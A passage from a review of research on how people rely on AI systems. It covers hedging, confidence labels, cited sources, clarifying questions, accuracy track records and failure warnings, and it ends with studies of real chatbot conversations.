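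A phrase's effect on reliance also depends on the setting. In the medical experiment, people accepted 73% of answers that began with a first-person hedge, perhaps because a full answer with links followed. Designers therefore can't assume that a phrase will have the same effect in their own product as it had in an experiment. *Rel-A.I* (2024) proposes measuring reliance on language models through people's interactions with them.

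### Explanations and sources

A system can also affect how much people rely on it without saying how sure it is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had generated right and wrong answers with ChatGPT in the summer of 2024 and added links from the search engine Perplexity. Each participant saw eight answers, one for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

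The first two rows of the table show the results. The last two show what share of final answers would be correct if Theta were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted when wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Accepted when right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Correct final answers, Theta 50% accurate | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
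| Correct final answers, Theta 90% accurate | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

With no explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues) had found a similar problem when 80 online workers used a model to check factual claims. The workers were faster with the model's explanations than with a search engine, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong.

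Showing sources had a more selective effect. It reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, while acceptance of right answers rose by 6, though that rise could have been chance. But showing an explanation alongside the sources, as many chatbots now do by default, undid most of the benefit. People accepted 77% of wrong answers shown with both, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone.

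The last row shows that the best design depends on how accurate the system is. Sources alone do best when Theta is right half the time, but at 90% accuracy they would do worse than an explanation, because people would reject too many right answers. The projection assumes that people would still accept right and wrong answers at the same rates if Theta were more accurate, but they might notice the improvement and accept more of both.

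Sources can help people who never open them, though probably not by much. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked links about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. When a wrong answer had sources, people who clicked rejected it 37% of the time and those who didn't rejected it 24% of the time, compared with about 20% when it had no sources. People who click may be more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment were genuine and mostly accurate, but invented links could make a false answer more convincing.

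Some wrong explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation had a contradiction and 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had a contradiction, so the difference may be due to those particular questions.

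### What "85% confident" means to users

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence displays through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. The team came from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

Eight Americans aged 16 to 29, interviewed for one study, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

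Suppose a coding agent reports that it is "85% confident" in a patch for the payment library. A developer who takes this to mean that the patch has an 85% chance of success may run more tests. If she thinks it means that 85% of the changes are sound, she may look for the faulty ones. If she thinks it means that the agent has already verified the patch, she may merge it without reviewing it. The last two interpretations would mislead her even if the figure were perfectly calibrated.

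The survey covered 1,000 Americans who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Four in five had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health (79%) or legal matters (77%), but fewer did for role-playing and games (42%). About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking about the chatbot's confidence was among the least common methods.

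These self-reported habits seem optimistic compared with the behavior of Theta's users, 61% of whom never clicked a link. Part of the difference may be that Theta's users had no personal interest in the answers.

### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block or finding the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

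Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of five:

- a small label showing high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful

The researchers assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right. People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

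Answers labelled high-confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those labelled low-confidence got 3.62. The ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so a label that carried no information affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. The label's effect was small, accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings after allowing for the other factors. The researchers found no sign that high confidence raised the ratings of right answers more than those of wrong ones.

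The choice of indicator mattered even less, explaining 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in first impressions. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages received the lowest trust ratings and small labels received the highest. The difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. In many comparisons, people who saw an indicator gave about the same ratings as people who saw none.

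Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Correctness now accounted for 49% of the variation. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.5 after a right one.

Confidence indicators may still be useful despite this result. A confidence label is evidence about whether an answer is right, so it no longer helps with that answer once someone knows, but people ordinarily have to decide whether to rely on an answer before they find out. Trust fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence, which Warren and colleagues see as a reason for caution about overconfident displays. But high confidence had also improved first impressions, so the larger drop may only reflect a higher starting level of trust.

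Participants rated medical answers lower for accuracy and trust than answers about gardening or maths, whichever indicator they saw. Every medical answer ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, which could have made people more sceptical regardless of the topic. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence cues work less well on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic in the accuracy ratings.

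Participants gave opinions but didn't have to choose whether to follow the advice, so the experiment can't show how many wrong answers a label would lead people to accept or reject.

### Why some cues are selective

The hedges in the medical experiment and the labels in the screenshots were both unrelated to whether the answer was right. Yet the hedges seem to have helped people reject wrong answers in particular, while the labels shifted opinions of right and wrong answers equally. The most likely reason is that people in the medical experiment had a question to answer and links to follow, so a hedge could prompt them to look for better evidence. People who saw a low-confidence label on a screenshot could do little except lower their rating.

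A cue can also be selective because it contains information. The confidence-matched explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but most participants didn't know enough to correct the wrong ones. Most of the medical participants probably didn't know enough either, but they could look things up. Those who saw no AI answers reported searching the web for 93% of the questions and got 74% of them right.

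An informative uncertainty cue helps most when the user can act on it. A developer can investigate a patch that the agent marks as doubtful. A customer waiting for a refund can't see the payments database, so a hedge in the agent's message would only worry her.

Feedback may be as important as expertise. In these experiments, people found out how often a given hedge came before a mistake too late to use the information. Someone who works with the same agent for months can learn that a mistake usually follows its "fairly sure", or she could see this in a display of its past accuracy.

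None of the experiments put participants' own health or money at risk, and higher stakes could change the results in either direction. A person with high blood pressure might check a dose much more carefully than a paid volunteer, or might be anxious enough to accept the first answer that sounds authoritative.

### Whether hedging protects people or just lowers trust

One argument for honest hedging is how heavily people rely on AI without it. In the medical experiment, people who saw unhedged AI answers got fewer questions right than people who saw none, and reported searching the web for only 19% of the questions. First-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Because the system was wrong half the time, this drop looks more like better judgement than a drawback of hedging.

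The opposing view is that hedges mostly reduce trust in all answers, so people reject good ones along with bad ones. The screenshot ratings support this view, as does the experiment by Bo and colleagues. In that experiment, highlighting the words a model was least sure of made people less likely to accept right advice as well as wrong advice, though the drop for right advice could have been chance.

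Which side is right depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose it is right in a share *a* of cases. A cue lowers acceptance of its wrong answers by *w* percentage points and of its right answers by *r* points. The cue reduces the total number of mistakes when

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*

It breaks even when *a* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *r*). In Bo and colleagues' experiment, *w* was 18 and *r* was 14, so the break-even point is 18 ÷ 32, or 56%. If the system is right 90% of the time, then in every 100 answers the highlighting prevents 1.8 wrong acceptances but causes 12.6 wrong rejections. The highlighting would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

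The impersonal medical hedges give almost the same result. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by 12. That puts the break-even point at about 57%, compared with around 70% for first-person hedges. All these figures are rough, and they show how adding a hedge changes acceptance of that answer, not acceptance of the answers left unhedged.

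Both experiments by Kim and colleagues used a system that was right half the time. They acknowledge that this is far below the state of the art for the factual questions they asked Theta. A hedge that helps users of such a system may be harmful on balance with a more accurate one, even if people react to it in the same way.

Honest hedges can do better than random ones because they appear more often on wrong answers. Suppose a coding agent hedges on 85% of its faulty patches and 15% of its good ones, and a hedge raises the developer's chance of rejecting a patch by the same amount whether the patch is faulty or good. The hedges then reduce her mistakes as long as the agent succeeds less than 85% of the time. If the agent hedges on 58% of faulty patches and 42% of good ones, the break-even point falls to 58%. Hedges at these rates separate bad patches from good ones about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex's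 reviews did, with an AUROC of 0.58.

GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of those tasks, so even its weak hedges would have reduced the total number of mistakes. Putting the same warning on every patch would have reduced them too, as it does whenever the success rate is below 50%. Honest hedging clearly beats a blanket warning only when the agent's confidence separates good work from bad reasonably well.

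### Questions that made people check less

An assistant can respond to doubt by asking a question instead of hedging, as the shopping and household agents in Matsnev's tests did. The answer may improve the work, but the exchange can make people less careful with the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

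The researchers prepared all the responses in advance. For each participant, one response met every stated requirement and two broke one requirement each. Participants could accept a response or ask for changes.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, one requirement broken | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted unchanged, all requirements met | 61% | 76% |
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

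Some of the extra acceptance was justified. The assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendations, and requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of responses to 11%. But people also accepted more of the faulty responses, even though these still broke a requirement they could read beside the chat.

In the group that answered questions, the effect was strongest when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of these responses, compared with 43% of responses with a mistake elsewhere. In one smart-lock response, for example, the assistant followed a participant's preference for installing the lock himself, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive and he needed it within one. Perhaps people felt that the assistant had already dealt with installation because it had asked about it. The tailored paragraph may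 also have looked more convincing, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The questions made people feel better understood and report less need to double-check, but didn't significantly change their ratings of trust in the assistant. Measuring only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

At the end of the study, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had recognised the specific problem had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something was wrong had left it unchanged 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing. Participants may have misremembered, especially after hearing the explanation, but the result suggests that vague doubt does little to make people change a faulty paragraph. A specific warning such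 as "Check that the lock arrives within a week" might work much better than a general one such as "I'm not completely sure about this plan", although the experiment tested neither.

Asking no questions would be a poor remedy, because the assistant would have to guess what people want. Zheng and colleagues suggest that software could check the parts of a response that draw on the user's answers more carefully, because people examine those parts least. An assistant could also ask users to compare the finished plan with their requirements, which would take more of their time.

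### From answers to actions

None of these experiments involved a system that took actions, and neither did the typical experiment in Raees and Papangelis's review. Zheng and colleagues came closest by adapting three of their six scenarios from agent benchmarks, but their assistant only made recommendations. Kim and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that their results may not apply to other uses of language models, including task automation.

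An agent's work can be harder to reject than a chatbot's answer, which a doubtful user can ignore. A developer who rejects an agent's finished patch may have to redo a dozen files by hand, so she has more reason to talk herself into accepting it. If an agent has already issued a refund by mistake, a warning in its final report that it was unsure comes too late to prevent the error.

An agent's confidence is also more ambiguous than a chatbot's. A chatbot's "85%" refers to one answer, though people disagree about how to interpret it, while an agent's could refer to its next command, its plan or the whole job. If an agent is 99% likely to get each of 20 steps right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all 20 right is only 82%. A user who sees "99%" beside every step could easily overestimate the chance that the whole job will succeed.

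In other ways, agents may be easier to supervise. When a coding agent hedges, a developer can run tests, read the changes and look through the trace, rather than just trust the work less. If hedges help mainly by prompting people to check, they could work better on code than they did on medical questions.

Repetition could strengthen or weaken that effect. The people in these experiments saw between one and eight answers, while a developer may see dozens of an agent's requests and reports in a day. She could learn from experience which warnings to take seriously. But people who repeatedly clicked "approve" in Claude Code stopped paying close attention, and they might stop noticing hedges for the same reason.

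Researchers could test this with patches whose faults they already know. Developers would review the patches over several weeks, with one group seeing the agent's confidence in each patch and another not. Counting the faulty patches each group accepts and the good ones it rejects would show whether the confidence figures help developers tell the two apart, and timing the reviews would show how much time the figures add. A third group could see the same figures shuffled at random among the patches. If the shuffled figures helped just as much, the benefit would come from the reminder to check, not from the agent's assessment of its own work.

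## Experiments that show people a track record or known failures

In most experiments on uncertainty cues, people judged each answer without knowing how often the system had been right before. A display of past results would give them that history, and a description of known failures would show them where to look for mistakes. Both can change how much people rely on a system, but there is less evidence that they help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. That benefit seems to depend on whether people can correct the mistakes themselves. The main experiments used classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) or systems whose answers the researchers had scripted, and none used an AI agent.

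### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), online workers in the US predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. After 20 predictions, a screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's, and they then made 20 more.

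In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others saw no figure. The figures came from four real models, which the researchers had tested on 500 other speed daters. But every group saw the same predictions, and 80% of the first 20 were right.

Before the feedback, people followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60%, 70% or not given. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched from their own answer to the model's. After the feedback, it accounted for only 1.4%. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

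The second experiment, with 757 people, used models that got either all or 55% of the first 20 predictions right. After a perfect record, people followed a model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. After a poor record, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied both stated and observed accuracy, and each affected how often people followed the model.

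People were right to learn from what they saw, but they probably gave it too much weight. Someone who considered both samples equally relevant would add 16 right predictions out of 20 to the earlier 450 out of 500, and lower her estimate only from 90% to 89.6%. But participants had read only that the earlier data set was "large", and may have suspected that the earlier test differed from their own task. A developer who has just rejected three bad patches might discount a log of 300 good ones in the same way.

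The experiments measured how often people followed the model, but not whether they followed it at the right times. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) points out that people can get more answers right by following a system more often, without getting any better at telling its good advice from its bad. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and a model 80%. If she adopts the model's answer in a random half of cases, she will be right 70% of the time. If she adopts it in a random 90% of cases, she will be right 78% of the time, but she will be no better at recognizing its wrong answers.

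### Explaining what an accuracy figure means

A stated accuracy can raise trust even when it ought to lower it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested this with a model that helped people spot deception. People trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was 50% than when they saw no figure, although 50% is no better than chance for a choice between "truthful" and "deceptive". Participants' own accuracy also improved, presumably because the model was better at the task than they were. If it really had been right only half the time, the extra trust would have been a mistake.

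Explaining a model's stated accuracy as a frequency, meaning how many predictions out of a given number are right, reduced trust. With that explanation, a stated accuracy of 50% had almost the same effect as no figure. But accuracy statements don't always raise trust. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials for people working with predictive models and found that combining guidelines with an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust.

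He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, studied analogies as another way to explain an AI system's stated accuracy. Participants made loan decisions before and after seeing AI advice, with access to the system's stated accuracy and an analogy for it, according to the dataset that He and colleagues later published. Recording both decisions separates people who changed their minds because of the advice from those who already agreed with it. Even with a clear analogy, a loan officer who understands what "90% accurate" means still doesn't know which tenth of the advice is wrong.

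### One refund figure or two

Separate figures for different kinds of task can overcome part of that limit. Suppose a refund agent handles 1,000 refunds. It gets 95% of the 900 routine ones right but only 60% of the 100 that involve more than one currency, so its overall success rate is 91.5%. A check takes the supervisor two minutes and always finds any fault, while a missed fault takes 20 minutes to fix. She should therefore check any refund with less than a 90% chance of being correct.

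| | Display shows 91.5% | Display shows 95% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds she checks | None | The 100 multi-currency ones |
| Time spent checking | 0 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Faulty refunds she misses | 85 | 45 |
| Time lost to missed faults | 1,700 minutes | 900 minutes |
| Total time | 1,700 minutes | 1,100 minutes |

With a different mix of refunds, the single figure would lead her to check too much instead of too little. If 200 of the 1,000 refunds were multi-currency, the overall rate would be 88%, and she would check them all, which takes 2,000 minutes. With two figures, she would check only the 200 multi-currency refunds and lose a total of 1,200 minutes.

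The supervisor might not discover the difference between the two types from experience. In the first example, the agent makes 45 mistakes on routine refunds and 40 on multi-currency ones. If she remembers the failures but not how many refunds of each type went well, she could easily conclude that routine refunds are the bigger problem.

The calculation assumes that both figures are based on enough refunds to be accurate, that the supervisor acts on them, and that she can spot a faulty refund when she checks it.

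### Telling people where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested displays much like the second refund display. They divided 225 online workers among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a warning on certain cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

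Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only two of five in one problem group and one of five in the other. Among the birds, for example, the problem groups were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. The AI was therefore right 73% of the time, although participants had read that it was 90% accurate.

| Task | Overall accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with working alone | Effect of warnings on the problem cases |
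|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Higher, by between 6 and 22 percentage points | None detected |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | None detected |
| Birds | Higher, by between 0 and 16 percentage points | Better on woodpeckers, none detected on wrens |

The woodpecker result is the best evidence for such warnings. Seeing only the AI's answers made people less accurate at identifying woodpeckers than people working alone, and the warnings prevented this. Across the whole bird task, people with warnings also did better than either the AI or people working alone.

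Participants made much less use of the warnings when judging whether reviews were fake. A review is either truthful or deceptive, so anyone who reads that the AI is 20% accurate should choose the opposite of its answer. Participants could have got 26 of 30 reviews right, or 87%, by following the AI on reviews without warnings and reversing its answer on the rest. Yet every group averaged less than the 73% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong.

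The group with warnings did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than the group that saw only the AI's answers. The significant gains were over people working alone, so they combine the effect of the warnings with the effect of having an AI. The warnings clearly helped with the woodpeckers, but the experiment doesn't establish that they improved overall accuracy. With about 25 people in each group, it could have missed a real benefit.

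The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

### Which mistakes people can learn to expect

People can also learn a system's weaknesses by working with it, if the weaknesses follow a simple pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The game assigned defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to recognise them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

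In one version, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to start playing well. Workers in general earned less when the pattern of errors had more parts, such as "red squares or small circles", or when the objects had more features.

Workers could still learn a pattern if Marvin was usually wrong on objects that fitted it and always right on the rest. But when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest, workers barely improved, and only about half made the best choice in a typical round. The refund agent's mistakes are like those in the second case, because it sometimes fails on routine refunds and often succeeds on multi-currency ones. Its supervisor would probably need a display to see the difference in reliability between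 the two kinds of refund.

The payments may explain part of this result. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern, a worker who accepted his recommendations there earned 4 cents each time. With a 15% error rate outside the pattern, the average fell to 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers had less reason to learn the pattern. Each condition had only 25 workers. The researchers also excluded workers who scored in the bottom quarter, so those who remained probably learned faster than a typical user would.

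### Updates that make users' knowledge out of date

An update can make an AI more accurate but leave its users worse off. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this over 150 rounds of the same game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new version made mistakes only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, and their results improved. For others, the new version also failed on objects that the old one had handled correctly. These workers did worse than they would have with the old version, because they lost money while relearning the pattern of mistakes.

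The researchers measure how well an update preserves users' knowledge with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose a coding agent completes 80 of 100 test tasks, and an updated version completes 85, including 72 of the original 80. The score is then 72/80, or 0.9. A developer who had learned to merge those 80 kinds of change without checking would now accept eight faulty ones, even though the agent's overall success rate rose.

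Some updates to real classifiers were much less compatible with the earlier version. When a model that predicts deaths in hospital was trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. Bansal and colleagues found that adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

A developer can't change how a company trains the model behind its coding agent, but when a new version comes out, she can run the old and new versions several times on the same tasks. She can then list the tasks that only the old version completed reliably, so she knows what to start checking again. She couldn't identify those tasks from a new version number and a higher success rate.

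### After a confident mistake

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked 297 participants' trust in a simulated AI system over 60 questions. For each question, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so only the confidence figure could help participants judge an answer.

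The system normally got 70% of its answers right. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right, and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. These confidence figures weren't strictly calibrated, although the researchers call them that, because every answer with confidence above 55% was right. But the figures separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96. Someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of answers correctly, and no other rule could do better on average. People who saw only these normal answers and got immediate feedback learned to interpret the figures about as well as anyone could, and judged 92% of the last 20 answers correctly.

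After the first ten questions, other groups saw between one and nine wrong answers that the system gave with 70% to 100% confidence, and then normal answers until the end.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet on the last 20 questions | Correct judgements on the last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
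| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

By the end of the experiment, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but they still bet less money. After the five mistakes, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. The effect of larger numbers of mistakes is less clear, because each group had only 27 to 39 people.

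Dhuliawala and colleagues also showed a group five correct answers marked with very low confidence. These answers reduced people's bets less than confident mistakes did, but the group's later earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question. So an agent that is needlessly doubtful can also do lasting damage.

Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident mistakes were all about maths or all about trivia, average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A supervisor who has seen several confident mistakes on multi-currency refunds might therefore start checking routine refunds too, which in the earlier example takes more time than it saves. Showing her a separate success rate for each type of refund could help her limit her distrust to the multi-currency ones, but the experiment didn't show people separate rates.

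The sessions averaged 6.7 minutes, so "slow recovery" means that bets stayed low for dozens of questions. The paper notes that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. Participants learned the truth after every answer, whereas a developer may not discover a bad patch until months later.

### Whether reliability information improves calibration

The woodpecker warnings and the betting game's control group provide the strongest support for the claim that such tools improve users' calibration. In both cases, people got better at acting differently on right and wrong answers. The speed-dating experiments show only that people respond to an accuracy figure, and a response to a misleading figure would look the same.

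Some changes in trust have little to do with how well a system works. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system's errors trusted it less than people who didn't. Whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no detectable effect on trust. A developer who labels failed runs to build an agent's track record might likewise lose trust in the agent even as it improves.

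*To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an earlier finding that, when people don't know a system's accuracy, they judge it partly by whether it agrees with them where they feel confident. A developer who is confidently wrong about a library would then rate the agent lower for correctly disagreeing. Even an imperfect track record might be a better basis for judging the agent than agreement.

Most of the evidence of harm comes from cases where the information was wrong or out of date. Stating an accuracy of 50% increased trust, an update made workers' knowledge of Marvin obsolete, and a few overconfident answers reduced people's earnings long afterwards. These results support keeping reliability information accurate and current rather than withholding it.

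It is hard to predict how large these effects would be with agents. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers who used an AI decision aid at work, notes that research on trust under uncertainty has generally relied on hypothetical or low-stakes situations. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) is closer to the case of agents because it studies how people delegate several kinds of task, but it still uses controlled simulations.

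### When warnings become too frequent

Reading a warning takes time, and people may ignore warnings that appear constantly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Cabrera and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue as a reason to show few warnings, and they limited theirs to short ones on 10 of the 30 cases. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw more detail about how a model worked became worse at spotting its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. A dashboard with a dozen reliability metrics could have the same effect.

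In the refund example, checking the 100 multi-currency refunds saves 600 minutes. If each warning takes ten seconds to read, warnings on those refunds alone would take 17 minutes, for a net saving of 583 minutes. If every refund came with a note about its type's success rate, reading all 1,000 notes would take 167 minutes. If the supervisor also grew tired of the notes and checked only half of the multi-currency refunds, the net saving would fall to 133 minutes. If she kept reading the notes but stopped checking refunds, she would lose 167 minutes and catch no errors.

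Participants in the warning experiment showed no sign of fatigue. Those with warnings improved by about 0.6 percentage points per hotel review and 0.3 per bird. But they saw only ten warnings each, in about 15 minutes. The experiment can't show whether a supervisor who saw ten every morning for a year would still read them.

The number of past failures is a poor guide to which warnings to keep. The refund agent makes more mistakes on routine refunds than on multi-currency ones, but a warning would prompt a two-minute check that avoids an average loss of only one minute on a routine refund, compared with eight minutes on a multi-currency one. Rare failures can also justify a warning if they do enough damage.

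## What users of deployed systems do and say

Experiments on warnings usually last minutes, while people use real products for months. In public and donated chatbot conversations, users visibly questioned almost three in ten answers. They questioned answers that contained a hedge only slightly more often than answers that didn't. Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. In surveys, people who distrust AI output say they still use AI heavily. Records of product use rarely show whether the system was right.

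### How often chatbot users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to let researchers record.

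A language model labelled each user message. The examples below are possible replies to a chatbot that has said refunds take five days.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without visible doubt | "Can I have store credit instead?" |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation | "Are you sure?" |
| Challenging | Disputes or corrects the answer | "Your website says ten days" |

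About a quarter of the messages didn't respond to a claim or recommendation that anyone could check. Of the remaining 368,644 messages, 28.7% were checks or challenges (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed 200 messages labeled "checking" and 200 labeled "challenging", and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

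Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. That group included 14.0% of the longer conversations about technical problems and 5.2% of those about writing. This may be because users find out quickly when a technical fix doesn't work.

### Claims of authority without links

In 31.9% of the qualifying pairs, the chatbot's answer referred to an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts. Only 1.33% of the answers included an explicit link. A user who reads that "studies show" something often can't tell which studies, and can only check within the conversation by asking the same chatbot.

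These figures probably overstate the gap. In a small manual check, only about two-thirds of the detected appeals to authority were real, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. Saved conversations can also lack links that users saw on screen. Perplexity's records keep most sources in a separate field, while the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no comparable field. But even counting that field, 39.8% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something had no source in the record.

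### Hedges and follow-up questions

Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.10 times as high when an answer contained uncertainty language, after adjusting for topic, model, answer length and several other factors. If users checked 20 unhedged answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 22 hedged answers for every 100 they accepted. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.04 times as high for hedged answers. The difference between 1.10 and 1.04 is small but statistically significant.

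When systems hedged in conversations about technical problems, users made 8% more checks relative to acceptances and 14% fewer challenges. Perhaps a user who reads that a fault "may be" in the driver has less to argue with and more reason to ask how to find out.

Other features had stronger associations with questioning. When an answer suggested verifying it, the ratios of checks to acceptances and of challenges to acceptances were both almost a quarter higher. In a simpler version of the analysis, the ratio of checks was 1.73 times as high for answers with links as for answers without them, and the ratio of challenges was 1.86 times as high. Links may make mistakes easier to spot, but chatbots may also provide more links for disputed facts, which people would question anyway.

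Hedges have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and hedges on 20 of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones. Users check 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones, whether or not the chatbot hedges. They therefore check 14 of the 80 hedged answers (17.5%) and 16 of the 120 unhedged ones (13.3%). Checking is about 30% more common after a hedge, even though the hedges had no effect. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic of each conversation's opening message, but not for how hard each question was or whether the answer was right.

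### What a transcript leaves out

In a transcript, a user who doubts an answer but moves on counts as accepting it. So does one who searches the web and finds that the answer was right. If the search shows that the answer was wrong, she may come back with a correction, which counts as a challenge. Transcripts are therefore more likely to miss a check that confirms an answer than one that finds a mistake.

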